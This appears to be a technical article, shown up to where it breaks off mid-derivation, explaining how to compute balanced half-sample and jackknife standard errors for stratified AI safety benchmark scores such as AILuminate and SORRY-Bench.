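# Balanced half-sample error bars for stratified AI safety benchmark scores

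## Stratified safety scores and their usual error bars

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed list of prompts that ask for something harmful, such as help with a crime or abuse aimed at a group of people. A tester sends each prompt to the model, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels the response harmful or not. The share of prompts that draw a harmful response is the model's harmful-completion rate. Benchmarks usually group their prompts by type of hazard. Survey statisticians similarly group cities or businesses before sampling them, and they call the groups strata.

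The rate depends partly on which prompts the benchmark happens to include. Another set of the same kind and size would have given a somewhat different rate, and an error bar estimates the size of that difference. One method, long used in survey work, takes half of every category, recomputes the score, repeats this for a planned series of half-samples, and measures how far the results lie from the full score. Safety evaluators mostly use simpler formulas, and the case for half-samples depends on where those formulas go wrong.

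### Two benchmarks with equal categories

AILuminate is an AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and self-harm. The official set has 1,000 prompts per category, or 12,000 in all, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it. Developers have a practice set of the same size and make-up, and MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool.

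Each category contains prompts written for two personas, a naive user who asks outright and a knowledgeable user who tries simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. Three main suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly over hazards and personas. They could also write some prompts as variants of a new seed prompt, so some of the 1,000 prompts in a category may share the same idea.

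SORRY-Bench is far smaller and has much narrower categories. According to the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset* (2025), the 2025 version has 440 base prompts, 10 in each of 44 categories, after its makers dropped an ambiguously defined "Impersonation" category. They also rewrote every base prompt in 20 ways, for instance with misspellings or in another language, which adds 8,800 variants of the original 440. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, count a response as fulfilling the request whenever it gives substantial content that directly helps with it, even if a warning comes first. They gave each category the same number of prompts because the ten earlier datasets they examined leaned heavily towards some topics, with fraud appearing over three times as often as self-harm.

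### The score as a weighted sum

Write p_h for the harmful-completion rate in category h, and W_h for the category weight, the share of the overall score that the category receives. The weights add up to one, and the overall rate is

p = Σ W_h p_h

where the sum runs over all categories. In Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, W_h is the share of the population that falls in stratum h, which the sampler is supposed to know. Nobody knows what share of all harmful requests concern defamation. For a safety benchmark the weight is therefore a decision, and equal numbers of prompts amount to a decision for equal weights: 1/12 for each hazard in AILuminate, 1/44 for each topic in SORRY-Bench.

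AILuminate's published score is the number of unsafe responses divided by the total number of responses. With equal categories, this equals the weighted sum. When each category's share of the sample matches its weight, survey statisticians call the allocation proportional and the sample self-weighting, because the plain average needs no correction. The shares no longer match if someone changes the weights without changing the prompts. Users do something close to this when they follow the SORRY-Bench card's suggestion to pick the categories they care about and disregard the rest.

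The standard error of the score is its estimated standard deviation over repeated draws of the prompts, with the same sampling procedure and the same model each time. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If the score is roughly normally distributed and the standard error is close to correct, about 95% of such intervals would contain the rate the benchmark is meant to estimate.

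### The pooled and the stratified formula

The most common error bar for a rate comes from the binomial distribution. It treats the n prompts as n independent tosses of one coin that comes up harmful with probability p, which gives

pooled variance = p(1 − p) / n

and the standard error is the square root. The categories appear nowhere in it.

The stratified formula works out a variance within each category and then adds them up:

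stratified variance = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h − 1)

with n_h the number of prompts in category h. The simple addition is legitimate because the draws in different categories are independent, so the covariances between categories are zero, as Cochran proves. The divisor is n_h − 1 because p_h(1 − p_h), computed from a small sample, comes out slightly too low on average. It also means that every category needs at least two prompts. Textbooks multiply each term by a further factor that shrinks the variance when the sample uses up a good part of a finite pool. Leaving it out is right if the prompts stand for a much larger supply.

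Why the two formulas disagree is easiest to see by splitting the pooled one. When each category's share of the prompts equals its weight,

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

The first sum is the variation among prompts within categories. The second is the variation between categories, and it belongs in the error bar only if the mix of categories could have turned out differently. In a simple random draw of 440 prompts, one draw might contain 15 prompts about fraud and the next 6, and a model that is weak on fraud would score worse on the first draw. SORRY-Bench always has 10 prompts per category, so its mix can't vary this way, but the pooled formula still includes the variation between categories.

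Suppose, for example, that a model has a rate of 10% in 22 of the SORRY-Bench categories and 70% in the other 22, for an overall rate of 40%. The pooled variance is 0.24/440, and the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The average of p_h(1 − p_h) within the categories is only 0.15, and the stratified standard error is 1.9 points, which makes the pooled interval about a fifth too wide.

For a safer model, stratifying barely reduces the standard error. If the rates in AILuminate's 12 categories were 1% in ten and 10% in two (again invented figures), the overall rate would be 2.5%, with a pooled standard error of 0.143 percentage points and a stratified one of 0.139. The reduction depends on the squared differences between category rates, which are small when all the rates are small, even if one is ten times another. Either formula would therefore be adequate for a well-defended model tested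 on a large balanced benchmark.

The pooled variance is usually too large under proportional allocation, but not always. Junker (2012), in the university course notes *Stratified Sampling Examples*, compares 30 balls drawn from one mixed population with 10 drawn from each of three urns. When the urns contain 10%, 50% and 90% yellow balls, the stratified variance is about 0.62 of the simple one. When they contain 10%, 20% and 30%, it is slightly larger, 0.00511 against 0.00497. Separating such similar urns lowers the variance by about 4%, but using a divisor of 9 for each urn instead of 29 for the whole sample raises it by about 7%. The reversal is partly an artefact, because Junker puts the true shares into a formula whose divisor corrects for using observed ones. Without that correction, the stratified variance is slightly smaller. But an evaluator with ten prompts per category and similar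 rates across categories may well get a larger estimated variance from the stratified formula.

With unequal weights, the pooled formula can understate the standard error. Suppose the invented AILuminate rates stay the same, but a company puts half the weight on one of the two categories at 10% and divides the rest equally among the other eleven. The weighted rate is now 5.9%. With that rate and all 12,000 prompts, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.22 points. The stratified formula gives 0.48, because half of the score now depends on 1,000 prompts.

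Real results give some evidence that fixing the mix makes ordinary intervals too wide, though they come from mathematics problems. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew repeatedly from MATH-500, whose problems fall into 35 cells by subject and difficulty. When every draw kept the same mix of cells, the ordinary 95% interval contained the whole pool's score 99% of the time. Some of that excess may come from drawing without replacement from a small pool, which also reduces the spread, as Qiu shows on another benchmark. When each draw instead took all the problems from 12 of the cells, so that the mix changed from draw to draw, coverage fell to 58%. The grouping was the same in both cases, so whether it narrows or widens the proper error bar depends on whether the design holds the groups fixed.

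### Miller's recommendation

Much current advice on error bars for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the true score as the model's average over that population. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent question scores is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the single scores. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of n, the number of questions. Miller recommends reporting the standard error in parentheses beneath every score, with a clustered version for questions that come in related groups.

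For scores of 0 and 1, as in a harmful-completion rate, this is the pooled binomial formula with a divisor of n − 1 instead of n. Miller's formulas have no term for categories of fixed size, so applying them unchanged to SORRY-Bench or AILuminate gives the wider interval calculated above. That interval is conservative as long as the weights are equal.

The interval's meaning depends on the assumption that the questions come from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions, and finds the simple-average interval valid only for the second. Prompts that people wrote or picked by hand raise a further problem, because they may not come from any such universe.

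The usual error bars can also be unreliable when the sample is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that central-limit intervals are fine for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow below a few hundred. AILuminate is comfortably large enough for these intervals. SORRY-Bench as a whole is near the lower limit, and a single SORRY-Bench category, with its ten prompts, is far too small. On a small stratified benchmark, ignoring the strata and using the normal approximation with too few prompts therefore cause errors in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

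### What safety evaluations report

AILuminate's error band covers only judge error, which Ghosh and colleagues believe is the largest of three major sources of uncertainty. The other two are prompt sampling and randomness in the model's responses. The band therefore doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of 12,000 prompts.

Recent research papers report two main types of sampling interval. *Membrane* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, uses Wilson intervals, a variant of the binomial interval that keeps a sensible width near 0% and 100%. For example, a defence that lets through none of 320 harmful prompts still gets an upper limit of 1.2%. A Wilson interval uses only a count and a total, so, like the pooled formula, it doesn't account for hazard categories. The other type is the bootstrap, in which the analyst redraws the prompts at random with replacement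 thousands of times and measures the spread of the recomputed scores. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) takes its 95% limits from 5,000 of these recomputed scores. *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for five separate safety tests and a bootstrap for their pooled average. Its bootstrap redraws whole groups of dialogues about the same harmful behaviour.

None of these papers uses half-samples, and as of early December 2026 no known safety evaluation does. The closest work in evaluation research is Qiu's paper, which takes its variance formulas from survey sampling but does not use half-samples. The method is regularly used elsewhere. *Function on Scalar Regression with Complex Survey Designs* (2025) describes it, under the name balanced repeated replication, for large US health surveys, many of which draw two groups of people from every stratum.

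The absence of balanced half-samples from safety work may not be an oversight. For a plain weighted rate with independent prompts, the stratified formula takes one line of arithmetic, and half-samples use only the same labels. Any benefit must therefore come with scores or samples that the formula does not fit. Miller allows for such cases, calling the bootstrap unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". Safety benchmarks can have both complications, since prompts may derive from a common seed and grades may depend on dividing one system's rate by another's. To be useful there, half-samples would have to give an error bar that respects the categories and is at least as trustworthy as the bootstrap, which safety researchers already know how to run.

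## How balanced half-samples estimate a variance

Half-samples are easiest to understand when every category, or stratum, has exactly two units. A unit can be a single prompt or a group of prompts, as long as the two units are independent draws made by the same method. According to *Function on Scalar Regression with Complex Survey Designs*, many large health surveys draw only two units per stratum because that is the minimum for estimating the variation within it.

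Write y_h1 and y_h2 for the harmful-completion rates of the two units in category h. The difference between them, d_h = y_h1 − y_h2, is the category's contrast. The category's rate is the average of the two, so the overall score is

p = Σ W_h (y_h1 + y_h2) / 2

and the contrasts are enough to estimate its variance:

direct variance = ¼ Σ W_h² d_h²

*Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (2026), which analyses an Indian survey with two independent subsamples in every stratum, explains the factor of a quarter. The squared difference between two independent results is, on average, twice the variance of one result. The mean of the two results has half the variance of one result, so the squared difference is divided by four to estimate the variance of the mean.

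An evaluator with a single weighted rate could use this formula alone. Survey offices reported more complicated results and wanted a method that didn't require a new formula for each one.

### The Census Bureau's random half-samples

The US Census Bureau devised half-sample replication before 1957 and sometimes used it for its Current Population Survey, which measures unemployment. The National Center for Health Statistics adopted it for its Health Examination Survey, in which doctors examined 6,672 adults between 1959 and 1962. The Center's staff sampled metropolitan areas and counties first and households later, then adjusted each person's weight to match census totals. The usual variance formula was long and only approximate for a result such as the share of divorced women with high blood pressure, and every report needed dozens of such results. With half-samples, the staff could instead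 estimate the variance by rerunning the same tabulation program on parts of the data.

The simplest version would compute a result once from all the first units and once from all the second units, but a variance estimated from that one difference is very unstable. The Bureau instead mixed the units, taking the first from some strata and the second from others. With L strata, there are 2^L ways to choose one unit from each.

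The algebra comes from the National Center for Health Statistics' *Replication* (1966), a report by the statistician Philip McCarthy of Cornell University. Take the half-sample that contains the first unit of every category. Its score is Σ W_h y_h1, and subtracting the full score p leaves ½ Σ W_h d_h. If the half-sample contains the second unit of some category instead, that category's term changes sign. Every half-sample score therefore differs from the full score by

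deviation = ½ (± W_1 d_1 ± W_2 d_2 ± … ± W_L d_L)

with a plus for each first unit and a minus for each second unit. The square of this is

deviation² = ¼ Σ W_h² d_h² + ½ Σ ± W_h W_k d_h d_k

where the last sum runs over all pairs of categories h and k. The first part is the direct variance. It is the same for every half-sample, because squaring removes the signs. The second part consists of cross-terms, and each one takes a plus if the half-sample has the same sign in both categories and a minus if the signs differ. Across all 2^L half-samples, any two categories agree exactly as often as they disagree. The cross-terms then cancel, and the average squared deviation equals the direct variance.

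The Center could not compute all of them. It had drawn only one area from most strata, so it paired similar strata to get two units per pair. McCarthy's simplified model of the survey has 21 pairs, which give more than two million half-samples. For its first few reports, the Center drew 20 of these at random. In a random selection the cross-terms cancel only roughly, which adds noise to the variance estimate.

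McCarthy calculated how much precision is lost by using a random subset of half-samples, assuming normally distributed data and 21 strata with equal weights and equal variances. Even with all half-samples, the variance estimate has a standard deviation of about 31% of the true variance, because it is based on only 21 contrasts. This rises to 38% with 40 random half-samples and 44% with 20. A 95% confidence interval becomes only about 3% wider with 40 half-samples and 6% wider with 20. McCarthy considered 20 to 40 half-samples quite satisfactory in practice, but the loss of precision was avoidable.

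The Census Bureau had already tried to reduce this noise. In one application with 85 pairs of strata and 40 half-samples, it put every unit in exactly 20 of the half-samples. McCarthy doubted that this helped much, because the noise comes from pairs of categories. Suppose two categories each have 20 plus signs and 20 minus signs, and their signs match in every half-sample. Each category is balanced by itself, but their cross-term has a plus sign in all 40 half-samples.

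### Four half-samples for three categories

McCarthy's improvement was to choose a small set of half-samples in which every pair of categories agrees exactly as often as it disagrees. For three categories, four half-samples are enough:

| Half-sample | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | − | + |
| 4 | − | + | − |

Categories 1 and 2 have the same sign in half-samples 1 and 3 and opposite signs in half-samples 2 and 4, so their cross-term is added twice and subtracted twice, and it cancels in the total. The cross-terms for the other two pairs cancel in the same way. Mathematicians call such columns orthogonal, which means that the entry-by-entry products of any two columns sum to zero.

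If p_r is the score of half-sample r, and R is the number of half-samples in a balanced set, then

(1/R) Σ (p_r − p)² = ¼ Σ W_h² d_h²

This identity holds exactly for any data. If the half-samples are chosen at random, it holds only on average, so two people who draw different half-samples from the same labels will report different standard errors.

In an invented example, a safety benchmark has three categories of 100 prompts each. Each category is split at random into two halves of 50, which serve as its two units.

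| Category | Weight | First half | Second half | Contrast (points) | ½ W_h d_h (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | +4 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | +10 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 of 50 (2%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | −4 | −0.4 |

The category rates are 8%, 15% and 4%, and the weighted score is 4.0 + 4.5 + 0.8 = 9.3%. McCarthy's four sign patterns give these half-sample scores:

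| Half-sample | Signs | Score | Deviation (points) | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + | 11.4% | +2.1 | 4.41 |
| 2 | + − − | 9.2% | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | − − + | 6.4% | −2.9 | 8.41 |
| 4 | − + − | 10.2% | +0.9 | 0.81 |

The squared deviations add up to 13.64, and their average is 3.41. The standard error is the square root of that average, 1.85 percentage points. The direct formula gives the same variance, 1.0² + 1.5² + 0.4² = 3.41. Category 2 has less weight than category 1 but contributes about two thirds of the variance because its halves differ by ten points.

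The individual deviations range from 0.1 to 2.9 points, so an evaluator who picked four half-samples at random could get a standard error anywhere between those two figures. The other four possible half-samples would add no information, because each is the complement of one in the table and has the same deviation with the opposite sign.

The stratified formula, which uses all 300 labels separately, gives 1.78 points for the same data. The two figures are close, but three contrasts are few for estimating a variance, and another random division of the same prompts could easily have produced a half-sample figure further from 1.78.

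### Why the deviations need no rescaling

Let V be the variance of the full score. A half-sample contains half the data, so its score A has variance 2V around the true rate. The method still doesn't overstate the error, because it measures the distance of A from the full score, and half of the data behind the full score is also in the half-sample.

The score of the complementary half-sample, B, also has variance 2V and is independent of A. The full score is (A + B)/2, so A deviates from it by (A − B)/2. The variance of this deviation is (2V + 2V)/4 = V, which is the variance the evaluator wants to estimate.

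For a simple average, the average of a random share f of the observations deviates from the full average with variance V(1 − f)/f, which equals V only when f is one half. A subset with 80% of the data deviates with variance V/4, so its squared deviations would need multiplying by four. Leaving out one observation in a hundred gives V/99. *Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2026) therefore includes a scaling factor that depends on the method in its general formula for replicated variances. For balanced half-samples that factor is 1/R, which turns the sum of squared deviations into an average.

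Dividing by R a second time, as one does for the standard error of an average of R independent measurements, would make the error bar too small. In the example it would be 0.92 points, half the correct value, and it would keep shrinking as the evaluator added half-samples from the same labels.

### Finding enough balanced signs

A benchmark with more categories needs more orthogonal columns, which come from Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus ones whose columns are orthogonal to one another, and its order is its number of rows. Each row describes one half-sample, and each category takes one column.

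The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of four. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) derives this by comparing three rows, and the same argument works with columns. Reversing all the signs in a row leaves the columns orthogonal, so we can make the first column all pluses. Every other column must then have equally many pluses and minuses, because its product with the first must sum to zero. In each row, the entries of any two of these other columns are plus-plus, plus-minus, minus-plus or minus-minus. Each column must balance, and the two must agree as often as they disagree. These conditions hold only if the four combinations are equally common, so the number of rows is a multiple of four.

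Nobody has proved the converse, that a Hadamard matrix exists at every multiple of four. McCarthy treated it as settled and concluded that the number of half-samples exceeds the number of strata by at most three, which is true for any realistic number of categories. Egan and colleagues report that matrices are now known at every multiple of four below 2,000, after three mathematicians filled the last twelve gaps in August 2026, the smallest at order 668. The smallest open order is now 2,396. Such gaps hardly matter for error bars, because an evaluator can always use the next larger order with a known matrix.

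The oldest construction, by James Joseph Sylvester, doubles a matrix that one already has. As Cook (2026), in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*, describes it, one writes three copies of the matrix in the top left, top right and bottom left of a square, and a fourth copy with all its signs reversed in the bottom right. Starting from a single plus, the first doubling gives the rows + + and + −. The second gives

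+ + + +

+ − + −

+ + − −

+ − − +

Without the first column, these rows are McCarthy's four patterns in a different order. Further doublings give orders 8, 16, 32 and so on.

Raymond Paley's construction gives matrices for many of the orders in between. One version gives a matrix of order q + 1 whenever q is a prime or a power of a prime and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The primes 11, 23, 43 and 47 therefore lead to orders 12, 24, 44 and 48. McCarthy printed a set of 24 half-samples for 21 strata that can be rebuilt from its first column. Each new column shifts the top 23 signs of the previous column down one place, with the 23rd moving to the top, and the bottom sign is always a minus. Applying the same rule to the 12-sign column + + − + + + − − − + − −, with the top 11 signs rotating and the last fixed, produces 11 orthogonal columns, one too few for AILuminate's 12 hazard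 categories. A column of 12 pluses is orthogonal to all of them and would complete the matrix, but it has a drawback.

### The constant column

If a category is assigned the column of all pluses, it contributes the same unit to every half-sample. This constant column is orthogonal to the others, so the cross-terms still cancel and the average squared deviation from the full score is still correct. But the average of the half-sample scores no longer equals the full score. It is off by ½ W_h d_h, where h is that category. *Effective Degrees of Freedom for Balanced Repeated Replication and Paired Jackknife Variance* (von Davier, 2026) proves that the replicates average to the full estimate, but the proof assumes equally many pluses and minuses in every column, so it does not cover this case.

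The shift matters if the evaluator measures deviations from the average of the half-sample scores, a common alternative to measuring them from the full score. The category with the constant column then contributes nothing to the variance. If category 2 in the example had been assigned the constant column, the variance around the average would have been 3.41 − 2.25 = 1.16, and the standard error would have been 1.08 points instead of 1.85.

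The remedy is to use a matrix with at least one more column than there are categories and to leave out the constant column. The default in the statistical package SAS allows this, because the number of half-samples is the smallest multiple of four greater than the number of strata, according to SAS's *Balanced Repeated Replication (BRR) Method*. That would be 16 half-samples for AILuminate's 12 categories and 48 for SORRY-Bench's 44.

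### The procedure

With two units in each category, the whole calculation takes five steps.

1. Number the two units in each category 1 and 2, in any order.
2. Choose a Hadamard matrix whose order is greater than the number of categories, drop its constant column if it has one, and give each category a column of its own.
3. For each row, form a half-sample from the first unit of every category with a plus and the second unit of every category with a minus.
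4. Recompute the score from each half-sample with the original category weights. Software usually does this by doubling the weight of each unit it keeps and setting the weight of the other to zero.
5. Subtract the full score from each half-sample score, square the differences and average them. The square root is the standard error.

According to the SAS documentation, sorting the data differently may change the results slightly, because it can change which unit comes first. The order doesn't affect the variance estimate for a weighted average, because swapping the two units of a category only reverses the sign of d_h, and the final formula uses only its square. The warning applies to more complicated statistics, such as the regression coefficients that this part of SAS computes.

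In 1966, recomputing a result many times was expensive, so for surveys with around 80 strata McCarthy proposed partially balanced sets. These repeat one pattern of signs over successive blocks of strata, so that 20 or 40 half-samples suffice. Some cross-terms remain, though fewer than in a random selection of the same size. Safety evaluators today don't need this compromise. For 12 categories, a laptop could go through all 4,096 possible half-samples, so balance only saves work by getting the same answer from 16. For 44 categories, there are about 18 trillion possible half-samples, and balance makes an exact answer feasible.

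The Center soon replaced its 20 random half-samples with 16 balanced ones. By then it had 24 pairs of units, which it fitted into 16 half-samples by treating two parts of the survey as if they were separate, a shortcut it acknowledged was approximate. McCarthy's report compares the half-sample variances with those from the pooled binomial formula for the share of people with high blood pressure in 30 groups, such as unmarried white men or women in service jobs. The half-sample variance was on average 1.31 times the binomial one, with ratios from 0.45 to 2.87. Much of the excess probably comes from the survey design, since people from the same place tend to be alike and the binomial formula has no term for that. McCarthy cautioned that the ratios were subject to sampling error and probably a little too high.

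### The same number from the jackknife

The paired jackknife gives the same variance without a Hadamard matrix. It drops one unit from one category, doubles the weight of the other unit there and leaves the remaining categories complete. The score then moves by ½ W_h d_h, up or down depending on which unit was dropped. In the example, the three movements are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.4 points, and their squares again add to 3.41.

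McCarthy noticed the agreement in 1966, and von Davier proves it in general. The proof also covers Fay's method, a variant that raises and lowers weights without dropping any unit. All three methods reduce to a sum of squared contrasts, one for each category. The half-sample scores are correlated because they share units, but the terms of the sum are independent because each comes from a different category.

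For a weighted average, the balanced half-samples give the same result as computing ¼ Σ W_h² d_h² directly. McCarthy wrote that in the simple linear setting both half-samples and the jackknife "obviously have no real utility". The agreement is still a useful check, because it shows that the method gives the right answer in a case where that answer is known. The exact agreement depends on the score being a sum of separate contributions from the categories. For a ratio of two rates, for instance, half-samples and the jackknife can give different standard errors.

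Cancelling the cross-terms also relies on the categories being independent. If the prompts in two categories share an origin, their errors may rise and fall together, and the true variance then includes a covariance between them. A fully balanced set removes the terms in which this covariance could appear, so its estimate omits the covariance, as do the direct formula and the paired jackknife.

### From a standard error to an interval

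Half-samples replace the binomial formula for estimating the standard error, but they do not give a confidence interval. The evaluator has to assume a distribution to calculate one, because four half-sample scores are far too few to read the interval's limits directly from their spread, as one can with bootstrap scores.

The standard error in the example is itself uncertain because it comes from only three contrasts. A normal distribution ignores this uncertainty and gives an interval of 1.96 standard errors either way, from 5.7% to 12.9%. A t distribution allows for it. With three degrees of freedom, one for each category, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval runs from 3.4% to 15.2%. SAS also sets the degrees of freedom equal to the number of strata. The choice of distribution makes far more difference here than the 3% to 6% that McCarthy attributed to random half-samples.

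McCarthy also considered counting signs to avoid assuming a normal distribution. When the statistic is the difference between two models' scores, this means checking whether every half-sample favours the same model. If the models were equally good, four independent half-samples would all agree 12.5% of the time. But any two half-samples in the set of four share one unit out of three, and McCarthy calculated that this overlap raises the probability to about 30%. For seven strata and eight half-samples, it rises from 0.8% to about 16%. Both calculations had to assume normal distributions, so counting signs did not avoid that assumption.

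## Dividing categories that hold more than two prompts

Balanced half-samples need two units in every category, but a SORRY-Bench category has ten prompts and an AILuminate category has 1,000. The three-category example therefore divided each category's 100 prompts at random into two halves. An evaluator can also divide a category into many random pairs, or halve it repeatedly and average the results. All three methods estimate the same variance, but some give a much steadier estimate than others.

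Survey statisticians have also developed a version that uses orthogonal arrays, which generalise Hadamard matrices to more than two units per category. Davison and Sardy, in *Resampling Variance Estimation in Surveys with Missing Data*, consider it impractical for many applications because it requires recomputing the score so many times.

### Halves, pairs and repeated halves

Randomly splitting each category into two halves takes the fewest calculations, with 48 half-samples for SORRY-Bench and 16 for AILuminate. But each category then contributes only one contrast, however many prompts it holds.

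The evaluator shuffles the prompts in a category, splits them into pairs, and treats each pair as its own small category. Ash calls such a pair a variance stratum in *Jackknife and Other Replication Methods with a Reduced Number of Replicates*, a US Census Bureau paper. A SORRY-Bench category has five variance strata and an AILuminate category has 500, and each stratum gets its own column of the Hadamard matrix.

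With labels of harmful or harmless, the variance from pairs takes a simple form. Two labels that agree contribute nothing, and all pairs that disagree within a category contribute equally. If D_h of the pairs in category h disagree, then

pair variance = Σ W_h² D_h / n_h²

Random pairing keeps this estimate unbiased. If k of a category's n_h responses are harmful, then k(n_h − k) of the n_h(n_h − 1)/2 pairs of prompts combine a harmful response with a harmless one, so a random pair disagrees with probability 2k(n_h − k) / [n_h(n_h − 1)]. Multiplying by the n_h/2 pairs gives an expected k(n_h − k)/(n_h − 1) disagreements. Dividing by n_h² gives p_h(1 − p_h)/(n_h − 1), which is the category's term in the stratified formula. The pair variance averaged over all possible pairings therefore equals the stratified formula, which is unbiased when the prompts are independent draws.

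Random halves give the same variance estimate on average as pairs, because the rate in a random half varies around the full category's rate with the variance the evaluator wants. However, the individual estimates are more spread out. For example, if three of the ten responses in a SORRY-Bench category are harmful, the stratified formula gives the category's rate a standard error of 15.3 points. With pairs, there is a two in three chance that the harmful responses fall into three different pairs, which gives a standard error of 17.3 points. Otherwise two of them share a pair, and the standard error is 10 points. With halves, there is a one in six chance that all three fall in the same half, which gives a standard error of 30 points. Otherwise it is 10 points.

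The three-category example has the same problem. About one random division in twenty would split the harmful responses as evenly as possible in every category, giving a standard error of 0.3 points instead of 1.85. With pairs, the standard error for those labels can't exceed 1.87 points and would usually be between 1.6 and 1.9, close to the 1.78 from the stratified formula.

The third choice uses repetition to reduce the variation that comes from splitting categories at random. The evaluator randomly divides every category in two, computes the half-sample variance, then reshuffles and repeats the process. The average of these variances is the final variance estimate, and its square root is the standard error. Davison and Sardy credit this method to the statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Jun Shao, who proposed it in 1996.

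For a weighted rate, each further division brings the average closer to the stratified formula, because the two differ only through the random division. Averaging over K independent divisions reduces the variance of this extra noise to 1/K of its value with one division. If the data were normally distributed, the estimate would be as steady as the one from pairs once the number of divisions equaled the number of prompts in a category. SORRY-Bench would need 10 divisions and 480 half-sample scores, compared with 224 scores for pairs. AILuminate would need 1,000 divisions and 16,000 scores, about twice as many scores as pairs need. Repeated halving makes more sense when a moderate improvement on a single division is enough.

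Davison and Sardy tested both forms of halving on data from the Swiss Household Budget Survey. They treated 9,275 households as the population and drew 500 samples of 1,332 households from its seven strata. For each sample, they estimated total spending on bread and cereals and the variance of that estimate. A single random split per stratum gave highly variable results. Averaging over 13 splits made them less variable, but the variance estimates were systematically too high, and a bootstrap with 100 resamples did better. The excess may come from their estimator, which adjusts every sample and half-sample to match known population totals and so isn't a plain weighted average. Repeated halving has no such bias for harmful-completion rates with fixed category weights.

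### Counting degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom measure how much independent information a variance estimate is based on. Kott (2020), in *The Degrees of Freedom of a Variance Estimator in a Probability Sample*, describes the usual rule, which subtracts the number of variance strata from the number of sampled units. Two halves in each of 12 categories make 24 units, so the rule gives 24 − 12 = 12 degrees of freedom.

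Kott also relates the degrees of freedom to the accuracy of the variance estimate. They equal 2 divided by its relative variance, so the variance estimate has a typical relative error of √(2/df). Taking a square root halves a small relative error, and the standard error is therefore off by about 1/√(2 × df). For the two benchmarks this gives:

| Benchmark | Division of each category | Degrees of freedom, at most | Typical error in the standard error | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
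|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Two halves | 44 | 11% | 2.02 |
| SORRY-Bench | Five pairs | 220 | 5% | 1.97 |
| SORRY-Bench | None (stratified formula) | 396 | 4% | 1.97 |
| AILuminate | Two halves | 12 | 20% | 2.18 |
| AILuminate | 500 pairs | 6,000 | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| AILuminate | None (stratified formula) | 11,988 | 0.6% | 1.96 |

AILuminate has 27 times as many prompts as SORRY-Bench, but with two halves per category its standard error is less reliable, because it has fewer categories. The t distribution compensates by making the interval 11% wider on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular standard error is too large or too small. Two evaluators who shuffle the same labels differently could easily report standard errors 20% or 30% apart. Thirteen repeated divisions would raise the 12 degrees of freedom to about 150 and cut the typical error in the standard error to 6%.

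The rule holds exactly only if the units are normally distributed with equal variances, which Kott considers rare in practice. Kott tested it on 281 Swedish municipalities, grouped into 108 clusters in 20 strata, by drawing four clusters from every stratum 10,000 times. For 80 sampled clusters in 20 strata, the rule gives 60 degrees of freedom. Across five variables, the number that would have produced correct 95% intervals ranged from 11.5 to 36. The lowest figure was for the only yes-or-no variable, which recorded whether a municipality's tax revenue per head passed a threshold. In a subgroup of municipalities, the figure for that variable fell to 6.3. Kott found no obvious explanation for this. The result matters here because a harmful-completion rate is also an average of yes-or-no outcomes, although Kott sampled clusters, not independent items.

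For independent prompts, the loss depends on the rate. The pair variance depends only on how many pairs disagree, and that number varies less than normal theory predicts if the rate is between about 21% and 79%, and more outside that range. If every AILuminate category had a rate of 1%, only about 119 of the 6,000 pairs would disagree, and the pair variance would have about 240 effective degrees of freedom. The stratified formula would have hardly more, so it would lose its twofold advantage in the table. Splitting each category into two halves would keep nearly all of that method's 12 degrees of freedom, since each half contains 500 prompts and its rate is roughly normal.

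### When a few categories dominate

Halves also lose degrees of freedom when some categories contribute much more variance than others. The standard correction is the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. If v_h is category h's contribution to the variance, which is ¼ W_h² d_h² for halves, and ν_h is the number of degrees of freedom behind it, then

ν = (Σ v_h)² / Σ (v_h² / ν_h)

With one contrast per category, every ν_h is 1. The formula then gives the number of categories if all contributions are equal, and nearly 1 if a single category supplies almost all the variance. In the three-category example the contributions are 1.00, 2.25 and 0.16, so

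ν = 3.41² / (1.00² + 2.25² + 0.16²) = 11.63 / 6.09 = 1.9

This figure tends to be too low. The formula requires the squares of the true variances, but an evaluator has only estimates, and the square of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the square of the true value. For a normally distributed contrast with one degree of freedom, it is three times as large. Von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, derives a correction from the general factor, (ν_h + 2)/ν_h. Applying it to every term in the denominator replaces ν_h with ν_h + 2. The squared total in the numerator is too large by (ν + 2)/ν, and solving the resulting equation for ν subtracts 2 at the end:

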